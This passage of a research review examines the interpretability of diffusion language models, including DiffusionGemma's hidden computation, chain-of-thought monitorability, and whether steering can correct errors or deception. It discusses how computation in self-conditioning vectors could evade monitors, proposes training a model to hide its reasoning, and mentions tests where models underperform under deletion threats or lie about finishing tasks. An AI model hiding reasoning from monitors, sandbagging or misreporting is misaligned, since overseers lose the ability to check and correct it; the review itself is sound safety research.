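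The analysis also covers only problems that both models solved. Dream solved 48% of the Countdown problems and Qwen 24%, with 20% solved by both. This leaves out the problems that only Dream solved, which make up more than half of its successes and are where a new mechanism seems most likely. The comparison also can't separate the effects of the training objective and the training data, because conversion changed both. Training Qwen further on Dream's data, but still autoregressively, would help separate them.

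### Attention targets that move

Many heads in autoregressive models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. In masked diffusion models, the most attended positions move between layers and denoising steps. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this attention floating in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*. In one example, the most attended position in the first layer moved from around position 17 to position 34 after step 14, and to position 46 after step 26.

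Dai and colleagues found that these targets were mostly formatting, with 61% line breaks and 29% end-of-text markers. Together they received a smaller share of attention than the first token does in Llama or Qwen. The heads that retrieve relevant words from the context were mostly in the middle and deeper layers, so Dai and colleagues propose that early layers organise the text's structure and later ones mainly process its content.

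Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found that sinks form differently in LLaDA and Dream, which have different training histories. LLaDA's sinks tended to form on particular kinds of token, such as full stops and line breaks. Dream's depended more on position, often starting at the rightmost blank and moving left as the text filled up. Rulli and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this reliance on position from its autoregressive parent. If so, the inheritance was only partial, because sinks in the autoregressive parent stay in a fixed location.

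They then blocked attention to the strongest sinks while the models solved school maths problems.

| Model | No sinks blocked | One blocked | Ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (autoregressive) | 85% | 2% | 1% |
| Dream | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| LLaDA | 76% | 75% | 55% |

Dream was converted from an autoregressive model, Qwen, but doesn't seem to depend on a single attention sink the way an autoregressive model does, although the autoregressive model in the test was Llama rather than Qwen. The diffusion models may also look more robust than they are, because Rulli and colleagues used the previous denoising step to choose which positions to block and would have missed any sink that had just moved.

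Dai and colleagues argue that moving attention sinks help diffusion models use information in the prompt. When they supplied retrieved documents, average scores on question-answering tasks rose by 25.7 points for LLaDA and 13.2 for Dream, compared with 9.6 for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama. When they moved the relevant document, LLaDA's attention followed it, while Llama's stayed on the first token. But they didn't test whether the advantage disappeared when the sinks were fixed in place, and the models differ in other ways, including their training data. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) suggests instead that moving sinks may make generation unstable, and proposes adding a special token to serve as the sink.

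A researcher reading an autoregressive model's attention map can often ignore the first token and read the rest, but with a diffusion language model they have to work out which positions to ignore at each layer and denoising step.

### Trained from scratch or converted

The strongest evidence that training history matters is that Dream's layers resemble Qwen's, while LLaDA's don't. Goel and colleagues also found that neighbouring tokens have very similar activations throughout the first half of LLaDA's layers, which suggests that each position contains a lot of information about the whole text. In Dream and Qwen, activations change substantially from one token to the next at every depth.

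Goel and colleagues' test of skipping layers gives less clear results. With four layers skipped, LLaDA kept an average of 93% of its original scores on two maths and two coding tests, compared with 65% for the base version of Dream, 43% for instruction-tuned Qwen and 29% for instruction-tuned Dream. Goel and colleagues suggest that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant of skipping, but they compare base Dream with tuned Qwen, and tuned Dream was less tolerant than tuned Qwen. LLaDA was far more tolerant than both tuned models, but it is the only diffusion model in the study trained from scratch, so its training data or design could also be responsible.

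Some mechanisms appear regardless of how a model was trained. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used causal tracing to find where LLaDA, Dream and two autoregressive models process facts. In all four, restoring MLP activations at the last token of the subject, in the early to middle layers, helped recover the right answer. LLaDA was not built from an autoregressive model, so both kinds of training seem to lead to this mechanism. The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests that they spread the processing more widely.

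If a diffusion model resembles the autoregressive model it was initialized from, that is weak evidence of inheritance unless diffusion models trained from scratch lack the same feature. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found an extra contribution from early attention layers in Qwen and Dream, and attributes it to their shared weights. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a large early attention effect both in Dream, using 432 facts, and in LLaDA, which was trained from scratch. The two studies may have measured slightly different things, but the LLaDA result makes inheritance a less convincing explanation.

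The order in which a model writes is also a poor guide to how it works inside. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) reports that LLaDA writes mostly from left to right, with small reversals of one or two tokens, while Dream's order is more flexible. This is the opposite of what one might expect from Dream's origins. The paper attributes it to the training data and especially to the decoding rules, such as keeping the most confident predictions, which are often the words right after the finished text.

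Developers can also choose how much of the parent to preserve. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Align*, converted small Qwen3 models while penalising changes in the direction of their activations:

loss = denoising loss + 10 · (1 − cosine similarity to the original model's activations)

The penalty applies at every layer and position. The original model reads the complete text, while the new one has to produce similar activations from text with blanks. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the penalty raised the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts from 31.1% to 40.5%. Peng and colleagues also froze the word embeddings and all the MLPs during conversion, and the results got no worse. Much of what the autoregressive model had learned was evidently still useful for filling in blanks.

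Existing probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are therefore more likely to work in converted models, especially when the conversion includes such a penalty. But similar activations don't guarantee that later layers use them in the same way, and Dream's results on Countdown show how much the computation can change. Peng and colleagues measured programming ability and didn't test whether old tools still worked. A direct test would be to add a steering vector from Qwen to Dream and LLaDA and compare its effects with those of vectors fitted to each model. The vector might work in Dream unchanged, but LLaDA's activations differ from Qwen's, so using it there would first require learning a mapping between the two models' activations.

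## How transparent is DiffusionGemma compared with the model it was built from?

In the tests so far, DiffusionGemma is about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it was built from, but how it reaches an answer is harder to work out. It passes vectors as well as words from one denoising step to the next, and these vectors are mostly guesses at the finished text. Probes and steering vectors made for Gemma 4 largely work on DiffusionGemma. Much of this evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which made both models.

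### What passes between denoising steps

DiffusionGemma uses the same transformer weights to process the prompt and to generate text. It processes the prompt with causal attention, as Gemma 4 does, and stores the resulting keys and values. It then generates text on a canvas of 256 positions, which starts as random tokens. Each position can attend to the whole canvas and to the stored prompt. When the canvas is finished, the model processes it the same way as the prompt and starts another. The model therefore generates canvases from left to right, but not necessarily the tokens within each one.

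DiffusionGemma can still generate text one token at a time with the same weights. Google DeepMind reports that in this mode it scores 79.8% on GPQA Diamond, between its diffusion score and Gemma 4's, but generates only 204 tokens per second, about a seventh of its diffusion speed.

At each denoising step, the network assigns every position a probability for each of about 262,000 tokens. The sampler draws a token for every position and keeps some of them, starting with the positions that have the lowest entropy. It adds positions as long as the entropies of those already kept sum to no more than 0.1. For example, with entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.2 and 1.5, it keeps the first four tokens and replaces the fifth with a random one. It selects again from scratch at every step. Denoising ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most likely tokens haven't changed since the previous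 step, or after 48 steps.

LLaDA passes only the partly filled text to the next step. DiffusionGemma also passes a vector for each position, which is called self-conditioning:

s = Σ over tokens (probability · embedding)

Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1, 0) and the embedding of "dog" is (0, 1), with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The average of the embeddings, weighted by probability, is (0.7, 0.3). This vector preserves both options, while the canvas can hold only one word at that position. At the next step, a small MLP transforms the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

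The vector remains even when the sampler replaces the token with a random one, so the network doesn't have to start its prediction over. The vector might preserve a steering edit in the same way.

### How much can the model compute out of sight?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, helps detect misbehaviour, partly because a transformer can do only a limited number of operations in a row before it has to write a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next.

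To calculate it, they break the network into operations on one or two numbers, and count operations that can happen at the same time only once. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums. Their example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first layer needs a multiplication and a ReLU, for a depth of 2.
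- The second needs a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output needs a multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. In practice, this method gives an upper bound, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

Every token Gemma 4 writes is readable, so its opaque serial depth is that of one pass through the network. DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on whether anyone can read its self-conditioning vectors. If nobody can, a single hidden chain of computation can run through all 48 denoising steps. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth for both cases.

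| Model | Opaque serial depth, upper bound | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last two rows imply that each step after the first adds 12,435 to the depth. The model normally stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would give a depth of about 160,000 to 210,000, roughly 8 to 10 times Gemma 4's.

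These ratios are imprecise because the automatic calculator also counts a sorting operation that sends tokens to different parts of the network and exists only for efficiency. That is probably why the calculator gives a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, a depth of only 13,750. But the gap between the last two rows is too large for this to matter much, so the comparison depends mostly on whether people can read the vectors.

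### What the vectors contain

Engels and colleagues tested how much of each vector the model needs. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. Suppose the network gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30%, "fox" 2%, and other tokens 8% in total. A 3% cut-off keeps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" and divides the remaining 10% equally among all the other tokens, so "fox" gets the same probability as each of the others.

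Keeping either the top eight tokens or all tokens above 3% was enough to match the normal model on coding, maths and science benchmarks. Stricter limits tended to lower the scores.

To find out what the remaining tokens were, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from real chatbot users, for up to four canvases and all 48 steps. They counted a token as explained if it met one of these conditions:

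- It was the final token at the same position.
- It was a final token up to ten positions away.
- It was similar to one of those tokens, meaning among the 50 closest in Gemma 4 31B's embeddings.

With the 3% cut-off, this explained more than 85% of the tokens even at the first steps. With the top eight, many more tokens were unexplained, especially late in generation. By then the network usually puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the other seven are mostly noise. Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carry hidden information, though.

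This is good evidence that the vectors mostly contain guesses at the text, but the test is lenient because a comma or the word "the" will often appear within ten positions by chance. Comparing the tokens with finished texts from unrelated prompts would show how much of the 85% is due to chance.

Other researchers followed up on the audit in August 2026 and traced most of the accuracy lost under stricter limits to the sampler. With less information in the vectors, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. The researchers gave the model up to 96 steps instead of 48, sharpened its probabilities less, and lowered the entropy limit from 0.1 to 0.02 so the sampler kept fewer tokens at once. With these settings, the model performed well even when each vector contained only the most likely token.

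Google DeepMind saw similar loops in an earlier version of the model, before reinforcement learning, when it had only 48 steps. Repetition made the next token easy to predict, so the entropy collapsed and the sampler stopped early. That version's vectors were intact, which supports the idea that a fast sampler can cause the loops by itself. But the gentler sampler also gives the model more passes to do intermediate computation on the canvas, so the extra information in the vectors may still matter at the speeds people would choose DiffusionGemma for.

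### When a second choice affects the answer

The August researchers also found cases where the model uses more than the most likely token. They asked DiffusionGemma to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet. It usually wrote G and J. Partway through generation, they raised the probability of H at the first position but kept G the most likely. One step later, the answer at the second position changed from J to K, which is three places after H.

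When the researchers added several letters at once, the probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than expected by chance. The model can therefore shift several candidate letters in parallel. They suggest this is easy because a shift can be a simple linear operation on the activations. They found no significant effect when the task involved multiplication or absolute values.

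In another experiment, the model produced the second choice itself instead of getting it from the researchers. Asked for a palindrome made of whole words, it first had "All leaves fall when leaves fall all" on the canvas and then changed to "All for one and one for all". The second phrase gained probability gradually before it replaced the first, and removing its tokens from the vectors could prevent the change.

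The researchers had to search for these examples. In both, a person can read the competing options from the probabilities, but a monitor given only the finished text could not detect those options.

### Can a monitor catch as much?

Engels and colleagues compared the two models on public tests of monitorability. In one type of test, they add a hint to a question and check whether it changes the model's answer. Another language model, the monitor, then has to tell from the response whether the hint influenced the answer. In another type, the solution requires a known theorem, and the monitor has to find signs of it in the reasoning.

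The monitor did about equally well on DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought on every test, and longer ones are generally easier to monitor, so length probably didn't give it an advantage.

However, the comparison covers only six of the 12 tests in the set. It leaves out five because at least one model didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt, and another because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The omitted tests include one in which a model may give wrong answers on purpose because the prompt threatens it with deletion, and one in which it may lie about having completed an impossible task. These two are closer to what a safety monitor is for than most of the six tests included.

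The tests also let the model reason over many canvases. On GPQA Diamond, for example, DiffusionGemma writes about 5,600 tokens per question, or 22 canvases. Each canvas is fixed before the next one starts, so the reasoning across canvases still runs in a readable order. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitorability could be worse for reasoning that fits within one canvas.

### Readable steps, unclear reasoning

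Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of the model's state, such as the tokens and vectors at one denoising step. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned that a text diffusion model's intermediate steps may not explain its reasoning, even if all of them are readable, although a chain of thought often does.

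DiffusionGemma does well on variable transparency, but Engels, McDougall and colleagues consider it less algorithmically transparent than autoregressive models. Google DeepMind's technical report cites their audit as evidence that the readable vectors preserve algorithmic transparency, which is a stronger claim than the audit supports.

The difficulty is that any position on a canvas can influence any other. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma settled on a length before it had chosen most of the words. After one step, it was almost certain that everything beyond position 55 would be padding, and the finished answer had 50 tokens. Engels and colleagues turn such predictions into an expected length:

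expected length = Σ over positions (1 − probability of padding)

If four positions have padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the expected length is 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. Across requests for different numbers of sentences, this estimate followed the real length closely after one step and almost perfectly two steps later.

The model can also correct an answer after working out the reasoning that comes later in the text. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning. By step 4, the model's most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct if 400 doesn't count. But DiffusionGemma sometimes commits to a wrong answer too early, especially when changing it would mean moving all the words that follow.

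DiffusionGemma also writes code out of order. In one example, it wrote the function's name first, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments that come before the loop.

Sometimes the model settles on a word before settling on its position, which Engels and colleagues call token smearing. While writing a function to check for balanced brackets, it gave the word "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions before settling on a few. In sequence smearing, whole sequences overlap. At step 3 of the squares problem, the model gave probability to both a one-digit answer and a two-digit one, most likely 12. The extra digit would shift every later word one position to the right, so each of those positions had probability for words from both versions. Someone who read only the most likely word at each position could get a mixture that matches neither version.

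In that example, the two versions differed mostly in spacing. Engels and colleagues suspected that the model might also keep two candidate sequences with quite different meanings at once. They found no convincing case, but the palindrome experiment seems to provide one.

The most important case for monitoring is when the finished text leaves out a necessary step. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, but to write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A person would need the intermediate steps to see where the later numbers came from.

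All of these are individual examples, and Engels and colleagues list how often such behaviour occurs as an open question.

### Answers that come before their reasoning

A diffusion model could settle on an answer and then fill in reasoning to justify it. The August researchers tested for this by replacing some of the reasoning on the canvas with random tokens, keeping those tokens fixed at every step, and counting how often the answer changed. If the answer rarely changes, the model probably doesn't depend much on the written reasoning.

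The tests used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting problems, hard arithmetic and problems with several linked steps. On harder problems, damaging the reasoning changed the answer more often, and the answer took longer to settle. Answers that depended little on the reasoning settled before it did, while those that depended on it more settled only afterward.

DiffusionGemma writes some of its reasoning after the answer, mostly on easy problems where it doesn't need the reasoning. The experiment doesn't show that it does this more often than Gemma 4. An autoregressive model can also have an answer before it starts to explain, but it still writes the answer last, so the order of writing doesn't reveal this. In a diffusion model, a monitor could check whether the answer or the reasoning settled first. Engels and colleagues also expect this kind of reasoning to be easier to study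 in diffusion models.

The two parts don't always settle in a fixed order, because generation partly follows the logic of the task. DiffusionGemma still tends to write from left to right, probably because of its training as an autoregressive model.

### Do tools made for Gemma 4 still work?

The August researchers also fitted interpretability tools on Gemma 4 and used them on DiffusionGemma, a kind of direct test that is missing for Qwen and Dream.

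They first compared the two models' activations on the same inputs. The similarity fell with depth, partly because of the extra training and partly because DiffusionGemma attends in both directions on the canvas. Most of the old tools still worked, though this drop had made that doubtful.

| Tool | Test on DiffusionGemma | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Separate texts on 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait | Largely transfer |
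| Steering vectors | Steer toward and away from a concept in 11 tasks, and have a judge pick out the text steered toward it | Largely transfer |
| Jacobian lens | Check whether an expected intermediate idea is among the 20 highest-scoring words | Largely transfers |

Most of the probes had at most 1,024 training examples each. Probes trained on DiffusionGemma itself, with attention in both directions, separated the concepts slightly better. This kind of attention may produce clearer representations, but DiffusionGemma's extra training could also explain the difference.

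Each steering direction was the usual difference between average activations, added or subtracted in layers 9 to 19. The judge saw both texts unlabeled and in random order, so guessing would be right half the time. A happiness direction fitted on Gemma 4, for example, also worked on DiffusionGemma.

The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that multiplies an intermediate activation h by a matrix J before feeding it into the output layer:

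scores = output matrix · J · h

J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the last layer, measured over ordinary text. It corrects for any difference between how the middle layers and the last layer represent information. In one test on poetry, the lens revealed a rhyme a line before the model reached it. In DiffusionGemma, a concept could also appear at a position before the word that triggered it, because earlier positions on the canvas can attend to later ones.

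Engels and colleagues had more trouble getting the plain logit lens to work well on the layers between one denoising step's input and its output, and they don't know why. They suggest trying a tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer. This seems promising because the Jacobian lens results show that intermediate layers contain readable information once a correction is applied.

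These results are encouraging for anyone who already has tools for Gemma 4, but they don't fully test those tools under diffusion. The probes read the last token of ordinary texts, not a canvas that is still half random, and some of the steering edits changed positions in the prompt rather than on the canvas. A probe or vector that works in these tests could still fail at an early denoising step. A shared direction also doesn't mean that both models use it in the same way, since conversion can change the circuit for a task, as it did in Dream.

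### Would the vectors stay readable?

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) would classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque serial depth whatever the audit found, because its rule is designed for developers to apply before they train a model. An intermediate state counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, and only if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed how the model interprets its outputs. The partly filled texts in LLaDA and Dream meet this standard, but DiffusionGemma's vectors don't, because a blend of word embeddings has no equivalent in ordinary text.

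Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that reading a model's internal states can fully replace a chain of thought, and expect it to work less well as models grow. They worry about how much hidden computation the design would allow in a more capable model. An audit of DiffusionGemma can't settle that, and they don't dispute the measurements made on it. Their rule can also miss problems, because it ignores whether the text makes sense. They suspect that even models like LLaDA, which have a low depth under the rule, will produce less legible reasoning than autoregressive models.

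Engels and colleagues share some of this concern. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from word embeddings, which keeps them close to readable words, but a future model might not build them this way. More reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could also make the vectors harder to read, but DiffusionGemma has already had some reinforcement learning, so a moderate amount doesn't seem to make them unreadable. Much larger canvases might let a model do all its reasoning within one canvas, where the order is hardest to follow.

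Reading the vectors would also make monitoring more work. With 12 denoising steps, a monitor would have 12 sets of predictions to examine for every token in the finished text. Engels and colleagues haven't tried this in a deployed system. As a harder test, they propose training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and hide that reasoning from its final answer. Giving one monitor the finished text and another the intermediate predictions would then show whether reading the vectors helps when a model hides its reasoning.

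## Does steering that can be seen in pictures overstate what interpretability can do for safety?

Steered pictures are good evidence that editing a model's activations can change its output. They overstate what interpretability can do for safety if we take them to mean that researchers could correct a wrong answer or stop a model from deceiving. We can confirm that steering made a face smile by looking at the picture, but we can't tell whether a model believes what it writes by reading the text. In the closest test on diffusion language models, a probe could tell correct programs from incorrect ones, but steering toward "correct" didn't produce more correct programs. Monitoring models is more promising than correcting them, because it only requires reading the activations.

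### What a visible edit can prove

Two pictures generated from the same noise, one with an edit and one without, show the effect of the edit immediately, and people can judge the pair blind. When three annotators did this for Mazur and colleagues, their agreement was between 0.71 and 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text generated without randomness allows the same comparison, but one changed word can alter everything after it, and researchers usually need another language model to score the result.

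Software can also check whether some pictures are correct, such as whether a sign contains the requested words or a scene has the requested objects. Meral and colleagues used such checks to test fixed vectors that they had fitted to models improved by reinforcement learning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 succeeded 15% of the time on 146 prompts that it had failed with three other random seeds. Adding the same vectors for every prompt raised this to about 78%, compared with 79% for the model improved by reinforcement learning. This is probably the best evidence from images that steering can do more than change a picture's style.

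### What a picture leaves out

Researchers often test steering on attributes that are easy to see. Rodríguez and colleagues tested activation transport on cyberpunk pictures, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* used cyberpunk and steampunk, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) used cyberpunk on 60 prompts. Using the same style makes methods easier to compare, but cyberpunk's neon lights are easy for a classifier to detect. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) states that its benchmark covers only attributes such as size, colour and material because recognition models can check them automatically.

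Published examples can also be the best picked from many. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and recommends testing methods on random or deliberately difficult tasks. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that a striking image can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the image represents it faithfully. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already expect.

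Their main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a network to its answer. Many of these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. The maps seemed convincing because people also pay attention to edges.

Steering is stronger evidence than a saliency map because it changes the output, but the name given to a direction can still be wrong. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people could often tell what a unit in a network responded to from the images that activated it most and least, but they did worse on less extreme images. Removing a concept raises a similar problem, because concepts removed from image models have often proved recoverable, as *When Are Concepts Erased From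 Diffusion Models?* (2025) discusses.

A more basic objection is that the properties that matter most for safety may not be visible. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that a capable model that strategically deceives people to avoid their control would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behaviour. They also argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. For instance, a model that gives a wrong answer whenever the user is called Alice may only have learned a reflex.

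Smith and colleagues don't discuss pictures, but their point suggests an argument against relying on them. Someone has to check the result of a steering test. If an edit is supposed to make a model honest, and the model then denies having a hidden goal, the edit may have worked or may have made the model better at lying. Interpretability was supposed to solve the problem of checking which of these happened.

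The same argument applies to much of the research on steering text, since a cheerful tone is as easy to notice as a smile in a picture. Code falls in between, because a correct program can look just like an incorrect one, but running it shows whether it is correct.

### Steering a program toward "correct"

In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models that write code. They had each model attempt programming problems several times and kept the problems on which some attempts passed the tests and others failed. This prevented a probe from succeeding just by recognising easy problems. They averaged each attempt's activations over the whole response at one layer, giving a vector h, and calculated

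direction = average h of passing attempts − average h of failing attempts

An attempt's score is the dot product of its h with this direction. They measured the probe by its AUC, the chance that a passing attempt scores higher than a failing attempt at the same problem. If two passing attempts score 5 and 2 and two failing ones score 3 and 1, the passing attempt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

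The probes did better than chance in all six models, and the best layer in each reached an AUC between 0.68 and 0.82. A follow-up on one of them, DiffuCoder-7B, gave an AUC of 0.842. To check that the probe wasn't just recognising untidy code, Miglani and colleagues made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=. The probe still distinguished passing programs from failing ones, with an AUC of 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on another.

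However, DiffuCoder's own confidence worked nearly as well as the probe. A measure based on the entropy of its predictions had an AUC of 0.838, and another confidence measure had 0.798. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an autoregressive model, confidence did slightly better than the probe (0.703 versus 0.677). Reading the activations therefore had no consistent advantage over using the models' own output probabilities.

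Miglani and colleagues then steered DiffuCoder on 30 tasks by adding the direction, scaled to 40% of the average activation's length, at each of 32 denoising steps. They tried steering all response positions and, separately, only those still blank.

| Edit | Programs that pass | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Toward "correct" | 14 | 24 |
| Away from "correct" | 5 | 16 |
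| Toward "correct", blanks only | 15 | 25 |
| Away from "correct", blanks only | 10 | 21 |
| Random direction, added | 15 | 22 |
| Random direction, subtracted | 14 | 24 |
| Random direction, blanks only | 16 | 25 |

The direction clearly has a causal effect, because steering away from "correct" did far more damage than steering in random directions. Part of the damage was to syntax, since ten fewer programs compiled, but even among those that compiled, only 31% passed, compared with 58% without steering. An earlier test with ten random directions showed a similar pattern. In that test, DiffuCoder passed 43% of the time both without steering and on average with random directions, 39% when steered toward "correct" and 30% when steered away.

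A study that reported only steering away from "correct" could have presented the result as successful control of correctness. But making a program worse is much easier than making it better, so a large effect in that direction is weak evidence that steering can also improve programs.

The experiment is small and compares the probe with DiffuCoder's confidence on only 95 attempts at 19 problems. Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they report. This favours the probe, so its lack of a clear advantage is more convincing. A pass rate on 30 tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so steering toward "correct" could have a modest benefit that the test missed. Repeated runs without steering gave different pass counts in the earlier test, so a difference of one program isn't evidence that steering had an effect. The researchers steered only DiffuCoder,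 and they didn't consistently record which versions of the models and datasets they used, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Why reading an error doesn't repair it

Miglani and colleagues suggest that "correct" is too general an instruction to be useful. One program may need a different loop condition and another a missing line, and a single direction can't make both fixes.

Studies of autoregressive models found the same gap between detecting errors and correcting them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and steered along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths they tried. In the five largest models, confidence also detected errors better than probes did. But this test of steering was narrow, because they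 edited only one layer at one position. Some of the models were also very small, and no edit can bring out a fact that a model never learned.

A medical study comes closer to showing a model that has information but fails to use it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. The model recognised 65 of the urgent cases, while a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. At best, steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had recognised. Steering with SAE features changed none of these answers.

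The probe's score may exaggerate how much information about urgency the model's activations contained. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and 132 of those 200 were urgent, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. I calculate from these counts that a probe that detected only a case's source would have an AUC of about 0.83. The SAE was weak, with about 1,455 features active per token, so its failure is little evidence about how better SAEs would perform.

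Reading and steering may also need different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false answers, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ, the usual steering vector. When λ is small, w favours the entries that separate the classes most reliably.

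Suppose the class averages differ by 2 in one entry and 1 in another, and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. With λ = 0, the probe's direction is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4), which relies almost entirely on the second entry, even though the averages differ more in the first. The probe can do well using this smaller but more reliable difference, but steering has to reproduce the larger one.

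Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions in three language models, setting the strength of each so that all of them disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of Δμ's steering effect, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as Δμ.

This difference can't explain the result on code, because Miglani and colleagues already used the difference between averages. Sadeghi and Becker also had little success correcting errors. They steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions, including some that a model had answered wrongly but got right in at least one of five other attempts. Steering corrected 3% to 11% of these, and random directions corrected about as many. Steering did make the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where their wrong answers varied between attempts, but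 only 2 to 5 points more often where they repeated the same wrong answer. Such steering could be useful, but it hardly affects confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

Even a direction that controls a model's answers may not make them truer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly and then removed SAE features. Removing features that influenced both a truth probe and the model's answer changed 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that influenced only the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But in a test on 800 statements, the edit changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true". It made the model say "false" more often, whether or not that was right, and accuracy didn't improve.

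### When a fixed edit does improve correctness

The image results by Meral and colleagues show that these failures aren't a general limit on steering, and they support the distinction between visible style and correctness. The average difference between the original and improved models recovered 61% to 79% of the gains in automatic scores that predict how much people would like a picture, but only 22% of the gain in rendering text and 12% of the gain in arranging objects correctly.

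Fitting the vectors to the improved model's predictions instead recovered 94% and 96% of those two gains. For text, most of the benefit came from a direction perpendicular to the average difference, so scaling up the average difference wouldn't have been enough. These vectors also acted in every block of the network, whereas the experiments on code and trivia edited one layer. A better edit might therefore repair code too.

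However, Meral and colleagues needed either a model that already gave better results or a reward that was higher for better results. They could get both because software can check the words on a sign. Unit tests could do the same for code. For deception, researchers would first need a reliable way to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. Otherwise, they might train an edit that only makes the model seem honest.

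### Do features that people understand steer better?

In a test of 90 SAEs on three language models, interpretability only weakly predicted how well an SAE's features steered. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ranked the SAEs by how well another model could predict when their features would activate, and again by how well the features steered. The rank correlation was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means that for two of these SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one would also steer better about 65% of the time.

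Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word improved steering by about half on average, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Choosing features for their effects therefore seems to work better than choosing them for their clear descriptions.

The descriptions may also be less informative than they look. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). But other parts still learned from the data in every version, and in one version the directions could move some way from their starting values, so the result is better evidence against the scores than against SAEs.

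They also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

### Is reading enough for monitoring?

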